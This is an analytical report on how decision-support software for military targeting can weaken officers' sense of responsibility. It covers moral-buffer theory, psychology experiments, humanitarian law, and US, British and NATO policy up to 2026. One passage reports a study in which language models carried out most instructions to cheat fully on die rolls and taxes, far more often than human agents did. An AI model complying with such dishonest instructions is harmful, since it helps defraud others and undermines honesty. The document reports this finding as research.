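An officer who can recognise a clinic mislabelled as a workshop may still not look for one. Making that effort may depend partly on whether the decision feels like their own. In a 2006 article, Cummings, then an engineer at MIT, argued that software can weaken that feeling. She used the term "moral buffer" for a device or process that lets people distance themselves from the harm their actions cause.

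### Cummings's argument

A crew can fire a missile from over 1,000 miles away and see the target only on a screen. Cummings thinks this makes it easier to kill without considering the consequences.

She writes that when software does a lot by itself and shows little of what it is doing, users start to treat it as something with a will of its own. Airline pilots, for example, ask about their flight computers, "What is it doing?" If the software is usually right, users may also treat it as an authority.

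Large organisations add to the problem by giving each person a small part of the work. People tend to try less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Cummings suggests that the computer becomes another member of the group, and that everyone else can pass responsibility to it.

The psychologist Albert Bandura described moral disengagement, in which people suspend their self-criticism to do something they would otherwise condemn. A moral buffer is something outside the person that makes this easier. The distinction is useful to designers because they have more control over external factors, such as what a screen shows, than over an officer's conscience.

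Cummings's main civilian example is APACHE, a hospital program that helps doctors judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended it as one source of advice. Cummings feared that after many accurate predictions, overworked staff would let its predictions determine when to withdraw life support, and a doctor could then feel that the computer had made the decision. APACHE is also better at predicting outcomes for groups than for individuals. If 95 of 100 patients with a certain score die, a doctor still can't tell from the score whether a particular patient will be one of the five who survive.

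Cummings's other example is a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought the dog made planning deaths feel more like playing a game.

She doesn't report any cases of doctors deferring to APACHE in this way, or any trial that tested planners with and without the dog. The dog is the weaker example because a planner can ignore it. APACHE is much closer to targeting software because its output can replace the doctor's decision.

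### Distance from the victim

Cummings supports the first step with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. According to Cummings, 70 percent of volunteers refused when the learner was in sight, compared with 35 percent when the learner was in a remote place.

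Milgram actually varied the distance in four steps, with 40 people at each. In his book *Obedience to Authority*, the results are as follows.

| Position of the learner | Volunteers who stopped before the highest shock |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only pounding on the wall | 35% |
| In another room, with protests audible | 37.5% |
| In the same room | 60% |
| In the same room, with the volunteer pressing the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 70% |

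Cummings's 70 percent therefore comes from the condition with physical contact, and the figure for a learner who was merely in sight is 60 percent. "Refused" is also too strong, because many of these people had given a number of shocks before they stopped. The corrected figure still shows an effect of distance, but a smaller one. Hearing the learner protest made almost no difference, which is a reason to doubt that adding a casualty estimate to a screen would do much by itself.

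Dividing the work had a larger effect. *Only giving orders?* cites a variant of Milgram's experiment in which somebody else gave the shock, and full obedience rose from 65 to 92.5 percent. An analyst who prepares a folder for others to act on is in a similar position. But Milgram's volunteers were obeying a person in the room who told them to go on. Cummings is also concerned about commanders, who have the authority to refuse, and the experiments did not test whether software could influence commanders in the same way.

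Cummings's other source on distance is Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who writes about the psychology of killing. Grossman holds that soldiers strongly resist killing at close range and that this resistance fades with distance. The chart she reproduces, which runs from hand-to-hand fighting to bombers, illustrates the idea but does not plot measurements.

Grossman's case for a natural resistance to killing relies heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, an army historian who claimed in 1947 that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War had fired their weapons in battle. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller found no sign that Marshall had systematically collected the data for this claim. Another historian, Robert Engen, later found that questionnaires Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the war did not support Marshall's account.

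Grossman also reports virtually no refusals to fire from long range. This may be because bomber and artillery crews work in view of one another, rather than because they are far from their targets. A rifleman can aim high unnoticed more easily than a gun crew can.

Drone crews are a better test, since they may work thousands of miles from the people they kill. In a 2014 study, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators. About 4 percent reported symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 percent of troops returning from deployment in other studies. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of Air Force drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for factors such as age and past deployments, they found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses.

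These studies cannot separate the effect of killing from that of night shifts and long hours, and some crews may hide symptoms to keep their jobs. Still, working through a screen from several thousand miles away clearly does not protect everyone, probably because a drone crew may watch a man with his family for days and then watch what the missile did.

An officer who reviews target folders may be far away and see little more than photographs of a roof before and after it collapses. The drone evidence counts against the idea that distance alone insulates people, but this officer, who also sees very little, may still be well insulated. Distress after a strike also does not show that anyone thought harder before it.

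### The machine as an agent or an authority

Cummings supports the claim that people shift responsibility to computers by citing interviews with 29 male computer science students. She concludes that educated people with plenty of computing experience hold computers at least partly responsible for errors. The researchers, Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett, summarized the results more cautiously in 1995. They reported that 83 percent of the students thought computers made decisions or had intentions, but only 21 percent (six students) consistently held computers morally responsible for mistakes. The students were also discussing hypothetical cases. An officer could blame the software for a wrong label and still feel responsible for accepting it.

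How a machine is described can also affect whom people blame. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, summarise an experiment by Petersen and Almor about harm involving an AI adviser. Some participants read that "Dr. AI" had given the advice, and others that a person had used an AI system to give it. The wording changed how they assigned responsibility, especially if they had little experience of such systems. It is easy to write "Captain Lee approved the target after reading the software's assessment" in a log instead of "the system identified the target".

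There is less evidence that officers regard software as an authority. *Robots in the moral loop* cites an experiment in which people obeyed robots in authority about as much as they obeyed humans in authority. But a targeting system normally gives no orders, and the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine.

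### Feeling in control

The sense of agency is the feeling of having caused something oneself. Psychologists can measure it by asking people about it directly, or by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People usually judge this gap to be shorter when they acted voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures with 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft. They had to turn a simulated aircraft away from other traffic. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it. At the next level the computer chose the heading, at the one after that it also dialled it in, and at the highest level it engaged the heading too. With each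 increase in automation, people felt less that they had caused the manoeuvre and judged the gap to be longer.

The last drop is unsurprising, since people at the highest level only watched. The earlier drops matter more for targeting because participants pressed the same button each time, yet the press felt less like their own act when it engaged the computer's choice than when it engaged their own. An officer who clicks "approve" under management by consent is in much the same position, so this is the most direct evidence for Cummings's view. However, the experiment was very small, and nobody in it could come to harm. Berberian and colleagues also left to later research the question of whether people who feel more in control perform better.

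Orders have a similar effect. In *Only giving orders?*, people who acted on somebody else's command had a weaker sense of agency than when they chose freely. Commanders showed no corresponding increase, since their time estimates were no shorter when they gave an order than when they left the choice to the other person. Everybody in a chain of command may therefore feel less like the author of the result.

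Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, added a machine to the chain of command. For a small payment, participants could order a real, mildly painful shock to another person's hand. In some rounds they decided for themselves whether to order a shock, and in others they passed on the experimenter's order. When they were free to decide, either a person or a simple robot carried out the order. Brain scans showed that activity in regions linked to empathy was equally low whether participants commanded or passed on orders, and lower than in an earlier experiment of the same design in which participants gave the shocks themselves.

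A second experiment recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The sense of agency did not differ between commanders and intermediaries, or by whether a robot or a human gave the shock. One brain response was stronger when the robot gave the shock, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of machines as moral buffers would predict.

The scans covered only 23 of the 40 people recruited. The researchers had to exclude 12 people who had ordered too few shocks, so the results describe people who were fairly willing to hurt somebody for money. The robot also carried out a decision that a person had made, whereas targeting software proposes a decision for a person to accept. These experiments support Cummings's point about divided work better than her point about machines.

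### Asking a machine to cheat

Somebody tells the software what to look for before an officer reviews its recommendations. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people behave when they instruct a machine. In their first study, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a program to do it, by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of honest or inflated examples for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

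| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| Through written rules | About 75% |
| Through examples | About 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's moral discomfort with explicitly telling a machine to cheat. To cheat with rules, a person has to write "if the die shows one, report six", whereas with the dial they can get the same money without telling the program to lie.

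The figure for the dial needs careful reading because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, and someone who turned the dial at random would pick it 14 percent of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers people had the program report.

When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary English, they asked for no more cheating on the die rolls from language models than from human agents. In a similar experiment about tax, they intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and people to declare 85 percent. But the models were much more likely to comply with instructions to cheat fully, carrying out roughly 60 to 95 percent of them, compared with about 25 to 40 percent for human agents. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often.

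Cheating for a few cents differs greatly from choosing military targets, and delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation under delegation in a game about a shared danger. But vague instructions are a risk in targeting too. A commander who asks for 200 targets by morning has not told anyone to accept weaker evidence, but an engineer may have to lower the confidence threshold to reach that number. If the commander instead has to set the maximum age of a photograph and the minimum number of sources, someone has to write down and sign the lower standard.

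### What people have to answer for

Cummings hoped that accountability could counter the moral buffer. She relied on an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), in which students used a flight simulator with an imperfect aid. Some of the students knew they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for response times or for tracking a moving target did not reduce these errors. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still reports that accountability for performance or accuracy reduced automation bias.

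The result suggests that people put their effort into whatever they expect to have to explain. A colonel who asks officers only why the target list is late is holding them accountable for speed.

Later evidence is sparse. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, except when they were held accountable. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, and its own experiment, with 40 people, was inconclusive. Nobody has established how long the effect of accountability lasts. An officer who has faced an interview every week for a year may behave differently from a student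 who faces only one.

Airline pilots did not respond when experimenters made them accountable. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable anyway, for their performance and for how they used the automation, checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) also reports more checking among students who felt this way. In the 1999 simulator experiment, Skitka found that aided students who felt they could shift responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. These findings are all correlations, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. If so, telling a careless officer "you are responsible" would achieve little.

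The 2000 experiment is also hard to apply to targeting because the students could get the right answer in every doubtful case by properly checking a reliable gauge. The experimenters knew immediately whether the students were right, whereas a targeting unit may never find out that it hit the wrong building.

Suppose two officers each review 1,000 target nominations, of which 20 are wrong. The careful officer catches 12 and lets eight through, while the careless one catches four and lets 16 through. If each wrong strike has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the careful officer will average 0.8 known mistakes and the careless one 1.6. A commander who judged them only by known mistakes would, because of chance, rate the careless officer higher nearly one time in five and rate the two equally about a quarter of the time.

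Fear of blame can also push officers to approve a target. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment in which people judged a drone pilot who had to choose between risking a child's life and risking a terrorist attack. They held the pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it. An officer who expects superiors to react the same way has a selfish reason to approve a doubtful target.

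Holding officers responsible for how well they check each target avoids some of these problems. A supervisor can pick ten of yesterday's approvals and ask what information the officer looked at, how old it was and what would have led the officer to refuse. Officers cannot rely on luck, because a poor check counts against them even if the target turns out to be valid.

The weakness is that officers may start checking for show, opening every photograph in the folder because the log counts them. Supervisors therefore need to judge whether the checks suited the target, and compare those judgements with how many planted errors the same unit catches in trials. According to research on accountability between people that Wilkins summarises, accountability helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, but do not know to whom. An officer who knows the colonel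 wants a long list can prepare a justification the colonel will like.

### One approver or several

A log entry that reads "approved by targeting cell" doesn't assign any specific judgement to one person. The log could instead name the officer who judged that the building was in military use that day and the officer who estimated the harm to civilians. This is meant to make each officer aware, while looking at the screen, of which judgement is theirs. It doesn't settle whether either would be legally responsible for a mistake.

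A required reason can serve the same purpose if it has to include a fact about the specific target, such as "Launchers in the yard on 3 June, no medical markings, analyst confirmed by phone", rather than "Agree with assessment", which would fit any building. At two minutes each, 340 reasons take about 11 hours of staff time a day, and the benefit disappears if officers let a language model write them. The software should require a reason for approvals as well as refusals, because a tired officer will find it easier to approve if only refusals require typing.

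Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, to limit social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. But in Skitka's own simulator, pairs made about as many errors as single operators.

Whether a second reviewer helps depends on how independent the two checks are. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60 percent of wrong targets stop 84 percent between them, if both work as hard as they would alone. If sharing the task made them work less hard, each reviewer's rate would have to fall from 60 to below 37 percent before the pair did worse than one person. That would be a severe drop, so independent checks are usually worth having. However, a second check also means rejecting more good targets. If each reviewer wrongly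 rejects 5 percent of them, the pair will reject almost 10 percent.

The calculation changes if the second officer sees the first one's approval and reads the same folder. Suppose the first officer relaxes a little, knowing that a colleague will also check, and catches 50 percent of the errors. The second then catches only a tenth of the remaining errors. Together they catch 55 percent, fewer than one officer who knew that nobody else would check.

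Cummings's advice is therefore sound when deciding who signs off on a target, but risky when deciding how many people check it. One named person can make the decision, while others each examine different evidence and record their findings before seeing anyone else's. If someone on the approval list cannot name something that only they check, the unit can remove their signature and give them something to check.

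## Assigning responsibility in law, policy and the chain of command

A unit can record one officer's name beside the clinic that its software listed as a missile workshop, but that does not determine what the officer, or anyone else, is responsible for. International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces may fight, places separate duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, on commanders and on states. A person can break one of these duties without committing a crime, and a state can owe compensation even if nobody is guilty.

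### The duty to check a target

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and refuse an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

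"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian considerations. Feasible checks on a launcher that is about to fire may take only a minute, while those on a workshop that will still be there tomorrow usually include looking for a recent photograph. Software can make more checks feasible. If it can find the newest image in two seconds, an officer can hardly claim there was no time to look. A commander who chose to strike 1,000 targets in a day also has a weak argument that the pace left no time for checks.

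The protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a building normally used by civilians, such as a house or school, has no military use. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to make commanders presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. But an out-of-date target folder still counts as available information, so neither presumption would have saved the clinic unless somebody had asked how old the entry was.

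In the clinic case, the duty to verify clearly applies to the commander who approved the list. It also applies to the targeting officer, if passing the target was part of deciding on the attack and not just a clerical step. The duty applies less clearly to the analyst who wrote the entry two years earlier or the engineer who set the software's confidence threshold, although either may have contributed more to the mistake than the aircraft's crew did.

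Courts judge these decisions by what people knew at the time. In 1948 an American military tribunal acquitted Lothar Rendulic, a German general, of one charge, the wanton destruction of northern Norway. He had devastated the region to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the judges accepted that he had honestly believed the danger was real. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that an investigation would ask whether it was reasonable to trust the intelligence, including the output of any AI system behind it. The answer depends largely on earlier decisions, such as whether anyone had tested the software on similar buildings and told the officer what it tends to get wrong.

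### Why honest mistakes often escape criminal law

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian buildings, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. An officer who believes that a clinic is a workshop does not intend to attack a clinic. The statute excuses any mistake of fact that removes the required intent, even an unreasonable one.

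Some courts have extended liability to recklessness. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, but that negligence is not enough. By that standard, an officer who saw ambulances at the door and approved the strike without caring what they meant could be guilty, but one who never opened the photograph probably would not be. Lawyers usually read the Rome Statute's test of intent as narrower than the tribunal's.

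In 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, having mistaken it for a building that the Taliban had seized. They killed 42 people. Military investigators concluded that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict but had not committed war crimes, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges.

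National military law can also punish negligence. In the United States, it covers negligent homicide and dereliction of duty through neglect. Either charge could fit an officer who skipped a required check, but a prosecutor would need to show what the officer had a duty to check, which is difficult if the unit never wrote that duty down.

If each target on a list of 100 has a 98 percent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The commander who approves the list can be almost certain that it contains a mistake without knowing which target is wrong. Criminal law generally considers each attack separately, and this commander has good grounds to think each target lawful. If near-certainty of a mistake somewhere on the list counted as intent, most commanders in any long air campaign would be criminals. But the error rate is relevant to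 the duty to take precautions. A commander who knows the rate, and knows of a ten-minute check that would find half of the errors, would struggle to explain not ordering the check.

### The commander's responsibility for other people's crimes

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes their forces commit. Under the Rome Statute, this liability applies if the commander had effective control of the forces, knew or in the circumstances should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them investigated.

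Command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, is hard to apply to a mistaken strike. Suppose a commander approved a target list after three analysts warned that the folders for the province were out of date, and the list included a clinic. If the officer who cleared the clinic as a target honestly believed it was a workshop, that officer committed no war crime for which the commander could be liable. The software cannot commit a crime either, because it isn't a person. A court would have to judge the commander's own decision to approve the list after the warnings.

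Responsibility is harder to assign when weapons search for their own targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the swarm searches for them one by one. If the swarm then attacks something unlawfully, it is unclear whether command responsibility applies to the commander who approved the original target. A commander using decision-support software at least approves a particular building, but may know no more about it than the brigade's commander knew about the scattered tanks.

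### The lawyer, the developer and the state

States that have joined the protocol must make legal advisers available to commanders. Advisers do not make the decision, so they answer mainly for the quality of their advice. An adviser who read "repair workshop" and never asked for the date of the evidence may have done the job poorly, but would be criminally liable only for something much worse, such as knowingly helping with an unlawful attack.

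American courts have largely blocked claims against developers. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. The government is immune from claims arising from its forces' combat activities in wartime, and the judges extended that immunity to the companies. Outside combat, the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects contractors whose equipment matches a design the government approved, provided they warned the government of any dangers that they knew about and the government didn't.

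That condition is a sensible model for software, because the developer often knows things that no officer could find out. For example, Shoker and Dorsey note that many language models are optimised for user engagement, which can encourage people to defer to their output. A developer who knows this and sells the model for target review without disclosing it bears some moral responsibility for the consequences, even if no court will hear the case.

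Under a rule that dates from the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is found guilty. It owes compensation if they break the laws of war. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks those laws, or whether the state is liable only if its forces failed to take precautions.

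Victims may find no court that will hear their claim. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it said was linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court refused to hear their claim because it raised a political question. Compensation usually comes through diplomacy or as a goodwill payment. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

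### The philosophers' dispute about blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that this does not hold for machines that learn, since their behaviour depends on experience that the maker never saw. In his view, nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve blame for what it does.

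Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that attacks soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers who is to blame. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and they could not foresee each choice. The commander did not choose the victims. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

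Others reply that the commander is always responsible. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that a lack of human control over a particular engagement does not mean that no human is responsible, since somebody decided to use the weapon. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues on philosophical grounds that commanders have enough control to be responsible when their orders determine whether the harm happens, even if they do not control how. The Pentagon takes a similar position. An official told CNN that operators and their chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. This position does not require a person to approve every strike. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that somebody would always be accountable, but that having a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was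 no longer possible.

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human takes the damage and the system's reputation survives. One of Elish's examples is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the attention went to the pilots' errors and less to the automation that had left them unready to fly by hand. A targeting officer with 20 seconds per building could easily end up in the same position.

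In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" that would prevent a gap in responsibility. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had been calling for such control since 2013 without an agreed definition. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

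The clinic strike fails the tracking condition. The commander had a reason not to bomb medical buildings, but the site kept its high ranking after the clinic opened because the software received no new information about it. The strike may also fail the tracing condition. If the officer did not know that the software ignored the age of an entry, and the engineer who did know was unaware that anyone was using the rankings to plan strikes, nobody in the chain had the understanding that the condition requires.

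### Where the positions really conflict

Several of these positions are compatible. Elish describes where blame goes, and Sparrow is concerned with where it fairly could go, so both could be right about the same strike. A military can also hold a commander accountable while Sparrow denies that the commander deserves blame. (Cummings's moral buffer is a separate matter again, because it concerns how responsible people feel.)

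Sparrow and Himmelreich disagree about how much control blame requires. Sparrow thinks the commander must have had a say in who was attacked. Himmelreich thinks it can be enough that the commander gave the order and understood its risks. An everyday example supports Himmelreich's view. Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend shares the blame for the crash, even though they didn't choose the road. But the lender knew the friend was drunk. A commander whose staff never passed on the software's error rate for the type of building being targeted is more like someone who lent a car to a friend who seemed sober.

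Unlike Sparrow, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think designers and organisations can prevent the gap. They also reject the view that a human signature is enough, because a system in which an officer approves every target can still fail both conditions. Their account is hard to test. An inspector can time an officer's review, but has no obvious way to measure whether a system responds to the right moral reasons, or to decide whose reasons are the right ones if the commander and the lawyer disagree.

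The case against holding the commander responsible is weaker for decision support than for autonomous weapons, because the commander chooses the pace, the staff and the software, and can stop at any time. This control justifies making the commander answer for the system as a whole, but not for a fault that the developer concealed. It also doesn't justify blaming the officer for omitting a check that the commander left no time to make.

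### American, British and NATO wording

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for it, called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive covers both autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

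Some requirements in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* would suit a targeting display well. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the interface, which should, for example, clearly show which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. The technology and its data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel and auditable by them. But if software recommends a clinic as a target and an officer then sends an ordinary aircraft to bomb it, the software is not a weapon system, and these requirements do not clearly apply. According to Just Security's article on the definitions, it is equally unclear where the directive would place AI agents that propose courses of action to a commander.

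The directive also does not define the appropriate level of judgement. American diplomats defended this vagueness at the United Nations in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. That is reasonable, since a crew shooting at an incoming missile and an officer reviewing a fixed building need different rules. But somebody still has to write those rules for each case, and an officer cannot tell from the directive alone whether 20 seconds is enough to review a target.

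Britain's equivalent is *Joint Service Publication 936*, issued in November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, summarises it as requiring "appropriate human oversight". The publication applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons, so it covers decision support. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, also cover AI in general. They call for appropriate judgement and care, and for clear human responsibility, but they guide member states and do not set out procedures for a targeting unit.

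The British and NATO rules therefore have a wider scope than the American directive, which covers a narrower set of systems in more detail. None of them specifies how long a unit should spend on a review or who may halt it. The Cove's article ends with five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

### Changes to the American rules in 2026

The Joint Chiefs' 2018 targeting manual is apparently no longer the latest version. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a new one in April without publishing it (summarised in Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*). Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts each action, but the new doctrine envisages AI systems that could start some steps themselves under a person's supervision.

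Much depends on which steps the software starts. Software that requests a new photograph whenever a folder gets old would have helped the clinic. Software that nominates buildings unprompted would add to the reviewers' queue, and the people who used to make nominations would no longer have thought them through. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. That could remain true even if software started every step up to the final approval.

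On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders faster adoption of AI across national security. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command, but the memorandum does not define human judgement or mention decision support.

It states that commanders and heads of agencies remain "responsible and accountable", but in context this refers to obligations about free speech, unlawful surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties, so it does not answer Sparrow. Foreign civilians near a target are covered by a more general requirement that AI systems comply with applicable laws and policies.

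The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list, still showed the January 2023 edition in mid-August. Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the deadline, described the update as still to come. An unpublished version could exist, as one did of the targeting doctrine. Senator Ruben Gallego had asked the Pentagon how it would prevent adversaries from manipulating its systems to cause friendly fire or civilian harm, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego, 2026). An enemy who tricks the software into listing a clinic as a target would share the blame for the strike, but a commander who knew this could happen would still have to guard against it.

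A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the executive can waive or reinterpret on its own, one specialist told Small Wars Journal (2026). The 2027 defence bill is the most likely way to pass one. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Systems would have to let a person supervise and stop them, and would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. In the same text, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The testing office that would check the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

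Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the Senate and House bills as they stood before the summer votes. The Senate's version covers military AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgement they need, and have personnel trained to question and override AI output. The House's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it explicitly addresses the gap in the directive by requiring the Pentagon to extend its policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the proposal to cover mission planning a "big change".

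Negotiators have to merge the two versions, and Congress usually passes the result in December or January, so any of these provisions could still be changed or dropped. Either version would improve on the 2023 directive for a case like the clinic, mainly through the records and the wider scope. But Just Security's comparison finds that the proposals do not specify how much time and information an operator needs, or address the pace of operations.

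### What the Anthropic dispute shows about human approval

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, which led to its break with the Pentagon. Their dispute over weapons was about systems that act without a person's approval. Several people told CNN that tools such as Anthropic's Claude were already sifting data in the Iran war and flagging potential targets for commanders.

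Both sides therefore relied heavily on the human approver. The company's weapons clause allowed its model to help find targets if a person made the final decision, and Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". Neither statement specifies what that person must know or how much time they must have to decide. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a similar assumption from IBM, that keeping a human in the loop helps ensure that "an actual person is accountable". It does ensure that a person's name is in the log, but that is also enough to make the person a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

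Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. She accepts that commanders make the final decision but thinks their ability to cross-check is eroding. If each review took half an hour and reviewers were busy 70 percent of the time, 5,000 targets a day would require about 149 reviewers on duty around the clock. A unit with only two reviewers would still comply with a contract clause that bans fully autonomous weapons.

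The dispute also affected who can stop a system. The June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use, or materially modify it without approval. Google's agreement to supply AI for classified work gives it no veto over lawful operational decisions, according to a Fudan University analysis based on press reports. There are good reasons for these limits. Troops could die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its forces fight. But if developers cannot stop a system, someone in the military needs the authority to stop it and the developer's knowledge of its faults.

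### Who must know what, and who may stop the process

The table shows one way to divide the work. No military is known to use exactly this scheme, and a small unit would have to combine some of the roles.

| Role | What this person must know | What this person may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The date and source of each fact in the folder | Any target in that folder |
| Targeting officer | What the software tends to mislabel, and the best evidence against this target | Any target under review |
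| Legal adviser | How old the facts are and how staff estimated the civilian harm | Any target, until the commander replies in writing |
| Commander | The error rate in current conditions, the time per review and every hold | Any target, the whole list or all use of the software |
| System manager | Each change to the model, data and thresholds, and every fault reported | The software, pending a check |
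| Developer | Known faults, and how the unit really uses the system | Nothing directly, but must report faults to the system manager at once |
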